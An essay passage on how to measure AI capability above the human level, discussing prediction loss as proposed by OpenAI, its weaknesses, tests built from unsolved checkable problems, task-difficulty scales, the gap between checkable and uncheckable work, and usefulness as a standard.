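In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that doesn't need test questions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mostly from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large amount of data, and that developers should compare their models by how well they do it. The measure is prediction loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average surprisal of the $T$ tokens in a text, calculated with natural logarithms:

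$$L = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it solves tasks, and finds it fascinating that the two are still so closely correlated. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the loss also has a physical meaning. With base-2 logarithms, it is the average number of bits per token needed to store the text with the model's help.

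OpenAI calculated the loss of its pretrained models on a sample of its own code kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The right-hand column shows each loss, $L$, converted into a probability, $e^{-L}$.

| Model | Loss | Average (geometric) probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
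| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

These steps are small for such large differences in what the models can do. The unit is exact, but it doesn't correspond to particular abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

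*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), covers 13 of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of research took effect at once. That would make the acceleration real but a poor guide to future speed. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI concedes that its sample of text was small.

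Losses are also hard to compare between models. Suppose one model divides a text into 250 tokens and has a loss of 1.0 per token, while another divides it into 200 and has a loss of 1.25. The total is 250 in both cases, so they predict the text equally well. Dividing the total by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens corrects for this. The effect of training data is harder to remove. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) used benchmarks instead of loss on a fixed text to compare models with different training data. In their small-scale experiments, better data from 2019 to 2025 reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If this also holds for the largest models, much of the progress in pretraining comes from changes in training data, which make losses hard to compare.

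A bigger gap in loss as a measure is that it misses everything that happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, points out that loss leaves out learning from results. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149.

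Ivanov (2026) estimated the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, the Epoch index still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code. This is evidence against another worry about OpenAI's curve, which is that loss on code fell mainly because newer models train on more code.

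Loss could reflect some abilities that people lack. A chemist may spend a month on an experiment and report the outcome in one sentence, and a model that could predict that sentence without the experiment would be doing something no chemist can. But the effect on the average loss would be tiny. If a new ability raised the probability of one token in 10,000 from 1% to nearly 100%, the loss would fall by about 0.0005, roughly a week's progress at the rate before 2026.

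A developer could also lower the loss without making a model more capable in any way that users would notice, for example by training it on more text in the style of the test sample. It is even easier to raise the loss without making the model less capable. Ivanov notes that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss, however capable it is. This matters because Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that their models won't cross until they can understand and monitor the models well enough. Kaplan fears that a developer could easily evade a limit on loss, or put more effort into learning from results. He would also track models' overall capability after all their training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

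### Problems that nobody has solved

People can often check an answer they couldn't have found. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. If a number has many hundreds of digits, there may be no computer that can find its factors in a reasonable time, but a laptop can check a proposed answer instantly by multiplying. A test made of unsolved problems whose answers can be checked this way therefore needs no answer key, and its scores aren't limited by what people can solve.

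Such a test measures whether a system can do what everyone else has failed to do. It counts solved problems, but these vary enormously in difficulty, and a problem's age is a poor guide to how hard it is. The 60-year-old problem that ChatGPT solved needed a known formula from a related area that nobody had tried on it. Factoring problems are easier to compare because the length of the number provides a natural scale of difficulty.

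Researchers can also count many small results instead of a few famous ones. In a study in METR's *Notes* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined rates of discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased them. However, a rate of discovery is less informative about any one system, because it also rises when more people and machines are searching.

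This measure is best at detecting abilities that people lack. A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count in full even if nobody could read it when it appeared, because checking it doesn't require a concept of the ability that produced it.

The number of open problems an AI system solves can rise without any change in the system. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will almost certainly solve the problem within a thousand attempts. A developer that announces 50 solutions may have tried 60 problems or 60,000. A model may also find an overlooked solution in an old journal, or solve a badly worded version of the problem that is much easier than the intended one. Each problem is a reliable test only until its solution is published, because later models can learn the solution in training.

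### Scales of task demand

Prunty and colleagues based their profiles of six models on ratings of how much of each ability a question demands. José Hernández-Orallo, Lexin Zhou and colleagues want to use such ratings as fixed scales for AI, so that a system's level doesn't depend on which people or other systems take the same test.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give the mathematics for a single scale. If $f_M(t)$ is the success of model $M$ on task $t$, and $h(t)$ is the task's difficulty, they plot

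$$\psi_M(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f_M(t) \mid h(t) = h\,]$$

which is the model's average success at each level of difficulty. Two models can both solve half of a set of tasks although one fails only on the hardest and the other fails on trivial ones. The curve separates them. A natural measure of capability is the difficulty at which success falls to 50%, and the unit is then a level of difficulty.

Dhar and colleagues also define a system's generality as $1/S_M$, where $S_M$ measures how widely its successes spread across difficulties. To calculate $S_M$, they take each difficulty's squared distance from the average difficulty of the system's successes, multiply it by the success rate at that difficulty, add up the products and take the square root. Oddly, this can give a more capable system a lower generality. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond has a generality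 of about 0.11, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 20 gets 0.04. The curve of success rate against difficulty is more informative than this single number.

Whether a difficulty scale can extend beyond the human range depends on how difficulty is assigned. If people rate the tasks, or language models rate them using rubrics that people wrote, the upper levels describe what experts find hard, and nobody has experience of the levels above those. Dhar and colleagues instead tie difficulty to the resources a task requires. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves with 10 disks and over a million with 20. That scale continues indefinitely without human judgment. But the same short rule solves the puzzle for any number of disks, so a system that knows the rule needs more moves for 20 disks, not more intelligence.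 A task's difficulty therefore depends on which methods the solver already has.

Demand scales could indirectly reveal an ability that people lack. If a system kept succeeding at tasks that its ability levels predicted it would fail, researchers would have reason to look for an ability the scales don't cover. They would first have to rule out memorization, because a system that has memorized the answers to hard questions also appears to have high ability.

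### Checkable and uncheckable work

The measures that work best above the human level rely on a check that is easier than the task. Some kinds of work have one and others don't:

| Work | What shows that the result is good | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring a number | Multiplication | An instant |
| A formal proof | A proof-checking program | Minutes to days |
| A new drug | Clinical trials | Years |
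| A housing policy | No agreed test | Decades, if ever |

Even work that looks checkable may be only partly checkable. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. The tests show that a program works in certain cases, but not that other programmers will want to build on it. Newer agents may write changes that maintainers accept more often, but the tests alone wouldn't show this.

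A maintainer who knows more than the agent can supply the missing judgement, but nobody can do this reliably above the human level. Suppose one new model is much better than its predecessor at proving theorems, and another is much better at advising governments. A list of new theorems would be evidence of the first model's improvement. The only evidence for the second would be the opinion of officials, who may not be able to tell its advice from the old model's, or may prefer the old advice because it is closer to what they already thought. A published comparison would therefore show progress in the first model and little or none in the second.

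Learning from results also favours checkable abilities, so "more capable" in an announcement may come to mean mostly "better at checkable work". This could happen without anyone deciding that advising governments isn't part of intelligence.

Some checks can measure capability beyond the human range. Someone who understands an economy should be able to forecast next year's unemployment better than someone who doesn't, and anyone can compare the forecasts with the official figures. But a good forecaster may still give bad advice, because they can know what will happen without knowing what to do about it.

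### Usefulness as a standard

One could argue that worry about the human ceiling is misplaced because usefulness to people is a valid standard at any level of capability. A passenger can tell whether a plane arrived without understanding its engines, and a patient can recover without understanding the drug. Similarly, if AI systems cured more diseases or made housing cheaper, people would know that the systems had improved. On this view, an ability that never makes any difference to anyone doesn't need measuring.

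Dhar and colleagues hold a related view, that we should ask how reliably models perform across a wide range of real tasks instead of how intelligent they are. They show that models with higher scores on Chollet's puzzles don't necessarily do better in people's votes on Chatbot Arena, or on ordinary tasks such as extracting names from documents. The votes are weak support, since people may prefer an answer that doesn't help them, and the standard has to be whether the answer helped.

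With that correction, usefulness is a good standard for most decisions about which system to use, but it is a less good measure of capability. A calculator that multiplies a billion times faster than another is no more useful for splitting a restaurant bill. A system may also be useless because nobody has given it a suitable problem, and abilities can do harm as well as good. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system can ignore its other abilities. But Pachocki and Kaplan want to know when developers should hold back the next model, and for that, even an ability nobody has found a use for yet matters.
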